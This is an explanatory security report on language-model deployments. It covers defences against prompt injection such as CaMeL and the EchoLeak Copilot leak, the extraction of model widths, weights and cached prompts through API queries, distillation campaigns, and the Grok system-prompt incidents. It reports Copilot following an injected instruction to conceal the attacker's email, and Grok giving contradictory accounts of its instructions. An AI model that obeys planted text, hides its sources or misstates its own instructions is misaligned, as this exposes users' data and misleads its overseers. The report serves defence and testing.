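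David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably make that check. Like Microsoft's red team, he wants developers to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can use every tool the model has. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

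He advises enforcing the limits in ordinary software outside the model. He endorses a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot could not have accessed internal files while it read an outsider's email. The rule would also have stopped it from answering reasonable questions, such as whether a supplier's emailed offer matches the company's contract, because that requires reading both documents at once.

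David C thinks training and labelling can make attacks harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase, as Aim's researchers did.

*The Framing Gap* (August 2026) measured how often a model leaked data when attackers presented the harmful request as something ordinary. With no defence, 21.2% of the attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 38.8% when the developers passed outside text to the model in a separate channel, and to 32.5% with SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to ignore instructions in such text. Neither defence helped against these attacks, but the comparison used one model, so other models may not show the same increase.

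Even a defence that stopped 99% of injected emails would probably fail against an attacker who wrote to 500 employees.

### CaMeL: making some attacks impossible

Other researchers accept that outsiders can fool the model and try to build a system that stays secure anyway. The best-known attempt is CaMeL (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted documents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains why CaMeL needs more than this division.

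Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send the latest budget to the address in Anna's last email. The planning model writes a short program to find the email, extract the address, find the budget and send it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Text planted in the email cannot add a step, but it can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Anna's. The program would then send the budget to the attacker.

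CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function written by a person, which checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. Here the budget's tag might list only the finance department, so the policy would refuse to send it to an unknown address. The wording of the email can't change the result, since the policy does not read it.

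The same distinction matters for EchoLeak because Aim's attack put the leak in the content of Copilot's answer without adding a step. Copilot searched, wrote an answer and displayed it, as it does for every question. Separating the planning model from the reading model would not have prevented the leak if the reading model had still received the email and the internal documents together. The tags could have stopped it, but only if the designers had realised that loading an image sends data out and had written a policy for it.

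### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks such as office work and travel booking, while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence.

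*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two injections still succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to act on a document that contained an instruction to make a payment, a kind of attack that CaMeL's designers do not claim to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quoted text as a successful attack. The first is a real limit, because when a user tells an assistant to do whatever a document says, tracking the origin of data does not reveal which of the document's instructions the user would have wanted.

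Later papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds a comparatively modest loss in exchange for much better security than filtering tools or marking outside text provides, and predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

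*The LLMbda Calculus* reports much worse results from its own reruns of CaMeL. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed so few tasks that the paper calls the result a "utility collapse". With the policies off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model. The paper presents a different system, RANDORI, as having near-perfect security without the loss of utility, which creates an incentive to emphasise CaMeL's weaknesses. Still, the reruns show that the policies provide much of CaMeL's protection, and a company that turns them off because staff complain about refusals may lose most of the protection it thinks it has.

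Some of the drawbacks come from the rule that a document may not decide the next step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the guarantee that outside text cannot redirect the agent holds only if the reading model controls no part of the sequence of steps. In one task rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file asked for. The program obeyed the user, but with the policies off, it gave the file's author control of the agent.

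Companies also have to write and maintain the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the planning programs use a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance what a program will do with data. But CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so a company that rents its model can use CaMeL without the provider's help. Other designs make similar tradeoffs. *CARI* (2026) lists FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, which also label data and enforce rules on where it may go, and Progent, which lets developers program limits on an agent's tools.

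The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because David C is writing about the model and the CaMeL paper is about the software around it. He cites the paper as one of the first major publications on reducing prompt injection through design. The remaining dispute is over how many useful tasks an assistant can do under such restrictions. The railway's refund assistant has three tools and gets predictable requests, so it could probably accept them without losing much usefulness. Copilot is harder to restrict, because people buy it to combine their email with everything else they have.

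### What a tester should check

Willison says that data theft becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". A tester can check for each of the three, and a company can stop this kind of theft by removing any one of them.

The first is outside content. The testers' map of the system already lists who can edit each source, but in a tool like Copilot it matters more who can add to a source without being noticed. Email, calendar invitations, shared files, support tickets and web forms all accept text from strangers. The testers can send one of their marked test messages from an outside account and record which of an employee's ordinary questions bring it into the prompt. The application's retrieval log shows this more reliably than the answers do, since a model can read a passage without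 mentioning it. A web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests to a website, will not help here. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, note that a conventional firewall of this kind does not detect injection into a model.

Next, the testers establish what the model can reach while outside text is in its context. Copilot could reach more than the passages needed for the question, including the chat history. The testers can place marked dummy records in each store and check which ones end up in the same prompt as the outside message. The company can then restrict which content may share a prompt. To defend against attackers who plant text, Natanzi and Tang recommend labels that record where content came from, lists of approved sources and least privilege. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default and include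 outside ones only when the user asks for them. An instruction in the system prompt to keep internal and outside sources apart would not be enough because, as Noumi and colleagues explain, a prompt does not control what the system executes.

The routes by which data can leave are the easiest part to test thoroughly, because testing them doesn't require the model. A tester can write an answer by hand, pass it to the program that displays answers, and see whether the browser contacts a server the testers control. The answer should contain links and images in every notation the format allows. This test would have exposed the gap in Microsoft's filter. For each permitted site, the tester checks whether strangers can publish there and whether any service on it fetches other addresses. Tool calls, outgoing emails, link previews and files saved to shared folders need the same checks.

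Reddy and Gujral compare eight measures theoretically and expect four to stop a zero-click leak: approved lists of links, a strict content security policy, a proxy that loads only signed images, and human approval. The first three restrict where requests can go. The railway could go further, with very little loss to its passengers, by displaying its assistant's answers as plain text and having its own program add any links from a fixed list.

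Last, the testers should check whether an employee could discover that an outsider's message had influenced an answer. Copilot's references left out Aim's email because the model had followed the email's instruction not to mention it. The program that retrieves the passages can display a list of the ones it supplied, without relying on the model.

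## What outsiders learned about production models through permitted queries

Researchers have sent ordinary requests from their own accounts and uncovered information that providers kept private. Zhou and colleagues list three things that an outside caller may observe besides the text of an answer: log-probabilities (the next-token probabilities, given as logarithms), embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and latency (the time a reply takes). One audit used log-probabilities to measure an undisclosed property of OpenAI's models. Another used latency to detect what other customers had sent. Anthropic alleges that rival companies collected its models' replies in bulk to train their own models.

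### How scores reveal a model's width

A language model turns a prompt into a list of d internal numbers, h, where d is called the model's width. Its last layer is a table of weights, W, with d columns and one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by h gives a score for every token, z = Wh, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The width is much smaller than V. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

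*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders can work out a model's hidden width, d, because it is smaller than the vocabulary. The model computes each vector of logits by multiplying the same matrix W by a vector of d numbers, so any collection of logit vectors spans at most d dimensions.

Suppose a toy model has V = 4 and d = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Internal numbers (a, b) then produce the scores (a, b, a+b, 2a+b). An outsider who knows none of this sends two prompts and receives (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, 1). A third prompt returns (3, 2, 5, 8), which is three times the first response plus twice the second. Every later response will also be a weighted sum of the first two. The four scores vary in only two independent ways, so the width is 2.

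For a real model, the outsider collects more than d responses and counts the independent ones. Rounding complicates the count because it keeps any response from being an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much each direction contributes and looked for a sudden drop from real variation to rounding noise. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they found the drop at 2,047. Five of their six estimates for open models were this close. The sixth was 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has a documented width of 768, but they then discovered that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

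The method also recovers W from the same responses, but only multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix. In the toy model, for example, doubling every entry of W and halving a and b would leave all the scores unchanged, so no outsider could tell the two versions apart.

### What the method recovered from OpenAI's models

No production API that the researchers knew of returned scores for all V tokens in the vocabulary. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens. It also let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a setting called logit bias, for example to keep answers to "yes" or "no". A caller could use the bias to lift any token into the top five, read its log-probability and subtract the effect of the bias. Repeating this for every token gave the full list of scores.

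OpenAI gave the researchers permission before they extracted anything, and it confirmed their results. They tested only the five models for which they had advance permission, and deleted the data afterwards.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not attempted) |
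| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate, not attempted) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate, not attempted) |

The paper says in one passage that the attack on the whole layer worked on all five models, but the notes to its cost figures say that the researchers did not carry it out on the last three, to protect the weights. The notes seem more reliable, because the paper gives measured errors in W only for ada and babbage.

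The extracted weights are not enough to run a model. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and a width of 4,096, W would hold 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or 131 million, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the other layers and no immediate practical consequence of having this one extracted. The width still matters commercially because it often indicates a model's total size, which companies keep secret. Their attack was the first to extract exact internal values from a deployed commercial language model. Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently.

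*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the method. Many models rescale their internal numbers to a fixed length before the last layer, which rules out the doubling and halving in the toy example and leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. The paper also looks for signs of what lies one layer deeper. A circle spans two dimensions, but a single number is enough to locate a point on it. Similarly, responses that span d dimensions may vary in fewer than d ways, and this can reveal a narrow layer beneath the last one. Such a finding gives outsiders some information about the model's design, but far less than a copy of the weights would.

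After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers say the changes resemble the defences they propose. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped callers from getting log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts, a combination useful to attackers.

### Why a stored prompt answers faster

Prompt caching is the inference server's reuse of stored results for prompts that begin alike. Before a model can start its answer, the server must compute a set of numbers for every token of the prompt. In a chat model, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts open with the same 4,000 tokens, the server can therefore reuse the numbers it stored for the first prompt and produce the first token of the second answer sooner.

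If customers share the cache, a customer who gets a fast reply can infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. For example, a law firm that suspects a rival is asking a model about a particular leaked contract could send the model the contract's first pages and time the reply.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, designed a test for such sharing. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, which played the victim. From a second account, which played the attacker, they sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, asked for a single token in reply, and recorded the time. For comparison, they timed fresh random prompts, which no other customer could plausibly have sent. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order.

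If the accounts share no cache, the two sets of timings come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of replies in each set that arrived by each possible response time and takes the largest gap. If 80% of the first set but only 30% of the second arrived within 0.4 seconds, the gap is at least 50 percentage points. If there is no real difference, the chance of a gap of D or more in the expected direction is approximately exp(−2D²nm/(n+m)), where n and m are the sizes of the two sets. With 250 timings in each set, a gap of 27 points or more has about a one in 100 million chance, the threshold the researchers chose before correcting for multiple tests. Network delays affect both sets alike, so they can hide a difference but will hardly ever create one.

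The researchers first tested a single account, then two users in one organisation, and finally two unrelated accounts. A full-sized test of a chat model used about 34 million prompt tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

### Seven providers shared their caches

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. Seven of those shared a cache between unrelated customers: Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected only an embedding model. OpenAI shared the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini only within a customer's organisation, and Anthropic, the eighth provider, did the same for Claude 3 Haiku. Both companies documented this.

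Eight is a minimum because the test can miss caching. DeepSeek's API reported how many tokens came from its cache, yet the researchers could not detect any difference in its response times. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, where the test found no caching. The paper discloses this and says the researchers tested every provider in the same way and told Together nothing in advance. They also published their code so others can repeat the test.

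An attacker could use the leak to confirm a guess about a long prompt, and the fastest replies identified stored prompts almost without error. The researchers could not reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time, because they could not reliably detect a single additional stored token and one wrong guess invalidates every guess after it. Each test also affects later ones, because the attacker's own request puts the guessed text into the cache. Song and colleagues had earlier reconstructed prompts, but on a local machine without network delays and with over 200 measurements for each token.

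Standard forms are the most likely target because an attacker who knows a form's wording has to guess only the few personal details in it. But detection got worse below about 1,000 tokens and was no better than chance for very short prompts. Someone who uploads a 40-page contract is therefore more exposed than someone who types a sentence about a late train.

Timing also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model processes text strictly from left to right. Embedding models come in two designs, and OpenAI had not said which it used. The timing showed that the server reused work on openings shared by different inputs, which is possible only with the left-to-right design.

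The researchers notified the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

### Copying a model by collecting its answers

A company may be able to copy a model's abilities without knowing its width or weights, by sending it many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Most providers' terms forbid customers from using the answers to build a competing model.

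On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these requests broke its rules, although each one could have come from any customer. The companies allegedly got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

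These counts and attributions are Anthropic's own. It says it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check this evidence. OpenAI made a similar accusation in the same month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

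Anthropic later gave much larger figures. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports the company's claim that operators linked to Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, ThePrint reported Anthropic's claim that Alibaba generated more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

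Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) puts Moonshot's share at about 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. Requests written by real people lack the repetitive structure that Anthropic had used to recognise distillation. If the allegation is true, the customers' messages, some of them sensitive, also went to a company they had not chosen.

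### How much does copying help?

Anthropic argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It uses this argument to defend limits on chip exports, so it has both a political and a commercial interest in the claim.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, doubts that the effect is so large. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, and Lambert thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model's later training. He still doesn't consider it crucial, because the best models now also learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks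 and improves from its own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace those attempts.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls the effect oversold. It says that a stronger model's answers are useful for starting a model off on reasoning, but are not the main source of Chinese progress.

American government agencies take the opposite view. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also says that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the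 passage as written is wrong, which is a reason for caution about the rest of the advisory.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In July 2026, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said that American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The foreign ministry gave a similar answer in September, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The charge of a double standard has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, says that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. However, Kimi K2.5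 is an open model that anyone may download, whereas the Chinese companies are accused of using false accounts.

Anthropic's basic claim, that somebody used many false accounts to collect Claude's answers, seems credible. It is much harder to judge from outside how much those answers improved the resulting models.

### Returning fewer scores

The protections against these techniques all cost something, usually to honest customers. Carlini and colleagues discuss several ways to block their own attack:

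| Change by the provider | Effect | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops the published attack | Developers lose a way to steer or restrict answers |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Stops the published attack | Developers can forbid words but cannot favour them |
| Refuse requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities | Makes the attack about ten times as expensive | Developers who need both at once lose a feature |
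| Add random noise to the scores | Stops the attack if there is enough noise | Scores become less useful to everyone |
| Limit logit-bias requests for any one prompt | Hides widths above a chosen size | The provider must track prompts across all accounts, which is itself a privacy risk |
| Add false dimensions to the last layer | Makes the model look wider than it is | The provider has to alter the model, and the true scores remain visible |

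The third change would disrupt few applications, since few need both features in the same request, but it only makes the attack more expensive. A tenfold increase would raise the $4 paid for ada's last layer to just $40. Providers also have to consider settings that look unrelated, because Carlini and colleagues suspect that letting users freely control the randomness of answers could leak scores too.

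Hiding a model's probability scores does little to prevent distillation. Distillation originally trained a small model to match a large one's probabilities, and Lambert notes that commercial APIs do not return enough information for that. The companies accused of copying Claude used its text output instead, which a provider cannot withhold from a paying customer.

The railway's app should pass only the answer from the provider's response to the passenger's phone. Gu and colleagues found that more than half of the APIs they tested returned the server's measurement of its response time, often in undocumented fields. Testers who read the raw responses should look for these timing fields as well as for scores.

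### Separate caches

Giving each customer a separate cache ends the leak between customers. The provider keeps most of the savings from caching, because unrelated customers rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Gu and colleagues also suggest delaying cached replies until they take as long as uncached ones. Customers would then lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save computing time.

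A separate cache for each customer does not protect the railway's passengers from each other, because they all reach the model through the railway's one account. A passenger who sent the same long text as another might get a faster answer. The app can prevent this by placing a random identifier for each passenger directly after the system prompt. The cache works only on identical openings, so passengers would still share the stored system prompt but nothing after it. Testers can check the fix with two passenger accounts and the timing test described above.

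### Rate limits and account checks

Finding ada's width took up to 2 million requests, or less than three days at 500 requests a minute. For a GPT-3.5 model, it took up to 40 million requests, or about eight weeks at the same rate, so a rate limit of 500 a minute would at least give the provider time to notice. The limit would also slow customers with heavy legitimate workloads.

Per-account limits work less well against someone with thousands of accounts. By Anthropic's figures, the first Alibaba campaign used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or about 26 a day per account. A busy programmer might send that many. The later campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A limit could catch that, but it would also catch ordinary automated programs.

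Providers look for accounts that act together, such as those that share payment methods, send requests at synchronised times or submit variations on one prompt. Anthropic says it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters used most, so genuine students and small companies now face stricter checks too. These checks don't catch buyers of records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have been buying such records.

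### Protecting the reasoning

Anthropic also restricts access to its models' hidden reasoning, which is valuable training material because it records how a model solved a problem. A customer's program sends a record of the reasoning back with the next message so that the model can continue its work. Anthropic says editing the conversation around this record is a common distillation technique. New API accounts can no longer make such edits on several of its newest models, although the edits also have legitimate uses.

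Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic measures this in extracted reasoning tokens, has banned tens of thousands of accounts, and reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests, a service with 10 million honest requests a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 of them.

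KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's figures. The distillers may also have moved to another provider, so a fall on Anthropic's own platform does not show that they have stopped. Anthropic says its defences led it to turn away sales of trillions of tokens, and some customers had to change their software. Since 24 September it has also charged for some requests that its filters block, which makes repeated attempts expensive but means a customer blocked by mistake may have to pay.

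The American agencies recommend going further, by subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Anthropic chose a more open approach for its Fable model, according to its announcement, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. When a filter detects suspected distillation, a weaker model answers and the user is told. Secret alteration might fool a distiller for longer, but according to the agencies' advisory, distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers would be less likely to run these checks, so a company wrongly flagged as a distiller would pay for one model and unknowingly receive worse answers, a failure of what Zhou and colleagues call service integrity. The open approach seems better for that reason, even if it alerts distillers, who can then change accounts.

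Lambert doubts that any of these measures can stop distillation while the best models are available through an API. A provider that considered the risk intolerable could offer its models only inside its own products, but he doesn't expect a leading company to give up its API soon.

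## Grok, 2025: prompt changes that bypassed review

In 2025, unapproved edits to a live system prompt twice reached users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and also replies to posts on the social network X when a user writes @grok. In July the X bot failed again after a software update restored discarded instructions to its prompt.

### February: an employee who did not ask

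In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, people on X noticed a line in its system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat credits an X user known as Wyatt Walls with the screenshots.

Igor Babuschkin, who cofounded xAI and led its engineering, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help. He also said that xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He did not say when the employee made the change, so outsiders cannot tell how long it lasted.

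Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should", because xAI lets users see Grok's prompt and they had found the problem. But no one had reviewed the change before they did. In another post, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes, he said he wished the employee had asked for confirmation first. If employees can choose whether to ask, review is a custom that the company doesn't enforce.

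Reverting the line did not establish what was influencing Grok's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have adjusted the model itself, which would not be visible in the prompt.

### 14 May: someone got round the review

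At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat prints in full, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The bot began to bring up "white genocide", a widely disputed claim about white farmers in South Africa, in replies to unrelated questions. One of these was about how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

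Outsiders again noticed the behaviour. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with documenting it first, and CNBC then reproduced it. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before publishing its statement late on 15 May.

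The change may have lasted longer than those few hours. On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Members of Congress later wrote that xAI had blamed this on the unauthorised modification too, but The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. If they were, the change still had some effect a day later.

xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes. It did not name the person, explain how they had done it, or publish the text they had added. The New York Times later reported that a staff member acting alone had added a warning about "white genocide", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Nobody outside xAI has confirmed the person's identity or motive.

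Grok's own replies are not reliable evidence of what happened. One blamed "some rogue employee", but a chatbot does not normally have a record of who edited its prompt, and the model may have picked this up from the news. Its reply to CNBC denied that it had been programmed to promote the claim, while other replies stated that it had been instructed to treat the claim as real. An investigator would need the stored prompt and the access logs.

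### What xAI promised

The statement made three promises:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* adds that a changelog, a record of each alteration, would accompany them.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A monitoring team would work around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

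### July: old instructions return through the code

On 6 July, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt. One was an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The change was public and, as far as anyone knows, approved.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran before the model received its text, and the update caused the program to append instructions that xAI had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). During that time Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

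xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. It immediately began looking for the cause, and it switched off the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Its method was ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour persists. xAI blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In threads that already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to join in.

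The Decoder's account of the New York Times analysis instead links the Hitler replies to the published instruction about political incorrectness. xAI removed that line on the evening of 8 July, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. But the line had been public for about 31 hours before the code update, and the problem peaked only after the update. xAI also put a similar line into its revised prompt, with an added request for "empirical evidence", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The code update therefore seems the likelier main cause. However, the two sets of instructions may have reinforced each other, and xAI's statement described its experiments but gave no data from them.

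### How the promises held up

xAI did publish prompts, and this was useful. Reporters could see the change of 6 July soon after xAI made it. The New York Times could also take the old versions, apply them to Grok through its API, and compare the answers to 41 political questions. By 11 July, the changes to the prompt had moved more than half of the answers to the right. A version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompt caused much of the shift. In May, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as the only major AI companies, among those it had checked, that made their system prompts public.

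But for 16 hours in July, the model received a different prompt from the published one. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending politically correct people was missing from the published history. xAI may have dropped that line before it began publishing in May, in which case omitting it broke no promise. Even so, the repository would have misled anyone who read it on 8 July. Willison observed that xAI updated the repository by hand and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

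It is harder to judge whether xAI kept its promise about review. By xAI's account, the July change was to the code that assembles the prompt, so nobody edited the prompt itself without review. xAI may therefore have kept its word, but unintended instructions still reached the model, which the promise was meant to prevent. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the code change.

xAI has also not described the checks it added in May. In a letter on 21 July, 14 senators and two members of the House asked the company which checks it had put in place and requested an answer by 11 August (U.S. Senate, 2025). The risk framework that xAI issued on 20 August lists system prompts among its safeguards but has no rule on who may change them (xAI, 2025). The December version adds role-based access controls under information security, where it discusses the theft of model information, but it also has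 no rule on prompt changes (xAI, 2025).

The monitoring team performed worst. The July update went live late at night, when a round-the-clock team should be most useful, but xAI says it first noticed bad replies the next morning. It then took more than three hours to switch off the bot. According to the letter from Congress, Grok repeated one antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour. In May, before the team existed, the unwanted replies had apparently stopped sooner.

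Switching off the bot did not remove what it had written or what others had written about it. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), when users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt again on 15 July and published the change.

### Controls on who may change production

Software companies usually keep code and prompts in a version control system, which records every change and its author. Production runs from one line of versions, called a branch. On a protected branch, the server rejects direct edits and accepts a proposed change only after it has passed the required tests and the required people have approved it.

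Two-person authorisation means no one can complete a change alone. This achieves little if the author counts as one of the two, so a company also needs to separate author from approver. The approval should lapse if anyone edits the text afterwards, or an author could get a harmless sentence approved and then replace it. The rules also have to apply to administrators, who can bypass GitHub's branch protections by default.

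A protected branch controls only the changes made through that branch. An employee may still be able to edit the live copy of the prompt in a database or an administrator's console. Signed configuration keeps such edits from reaching the model. After approval, a separate service uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the prompt's exact text. The program that calls the model checks the signature and rejects any prompt that does not match. An employee who changes even one word would need the key to produce a valid signature. Unlike the fingerprints suggested for Lilli's prompts, signatures do not depend on a protected list.

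The July incident shows a weakness in this design. xAI may well have approved the old instructions when it first used them, so a signature on them would still be valid. The signature should cover a version number, and the program should refuse versions the company has withdrawn. The signature should also cover all the standing instructions the model receives, including any that other code appends.

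Engineers sometimes have to act when no colleague is available to approve a change. For these emergencies, companies provide what is often called "break-glass" access, which gives one person extra rights for a short period, such as an hour. The system alerts other staff immediately and records every action on a separate machine, and a colleague reviews the record the next day. The safest arrangement lets the engineer only restore the last approved prompt or switch off the model without approval, since an emergency does not require writing new instructions.

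Finally, a program can regularly compare the live prompt with the approved one. It has to ignore parts that legitimately vary, such as the date and the user's message, and check the prompt just before it reaches the model. Comparing only the stored prompt with the approved copy would have found no difference in July, because the code added the old instructions later.

How much each control would have helped depends on the incident:

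| Control | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected branch with a separate approver | Prevented it, unless the approver also liked the line | Prevented it only if no other route to production existed; xAI already had a review | Probably no help, because the reviewers would have been looking at code and not at a new prompt |
| Signature check just before the model | Prevented it | Prevented it, unless the employee could use the signing key | Prevented it if the signature covered all the instructions and old versions had expired |
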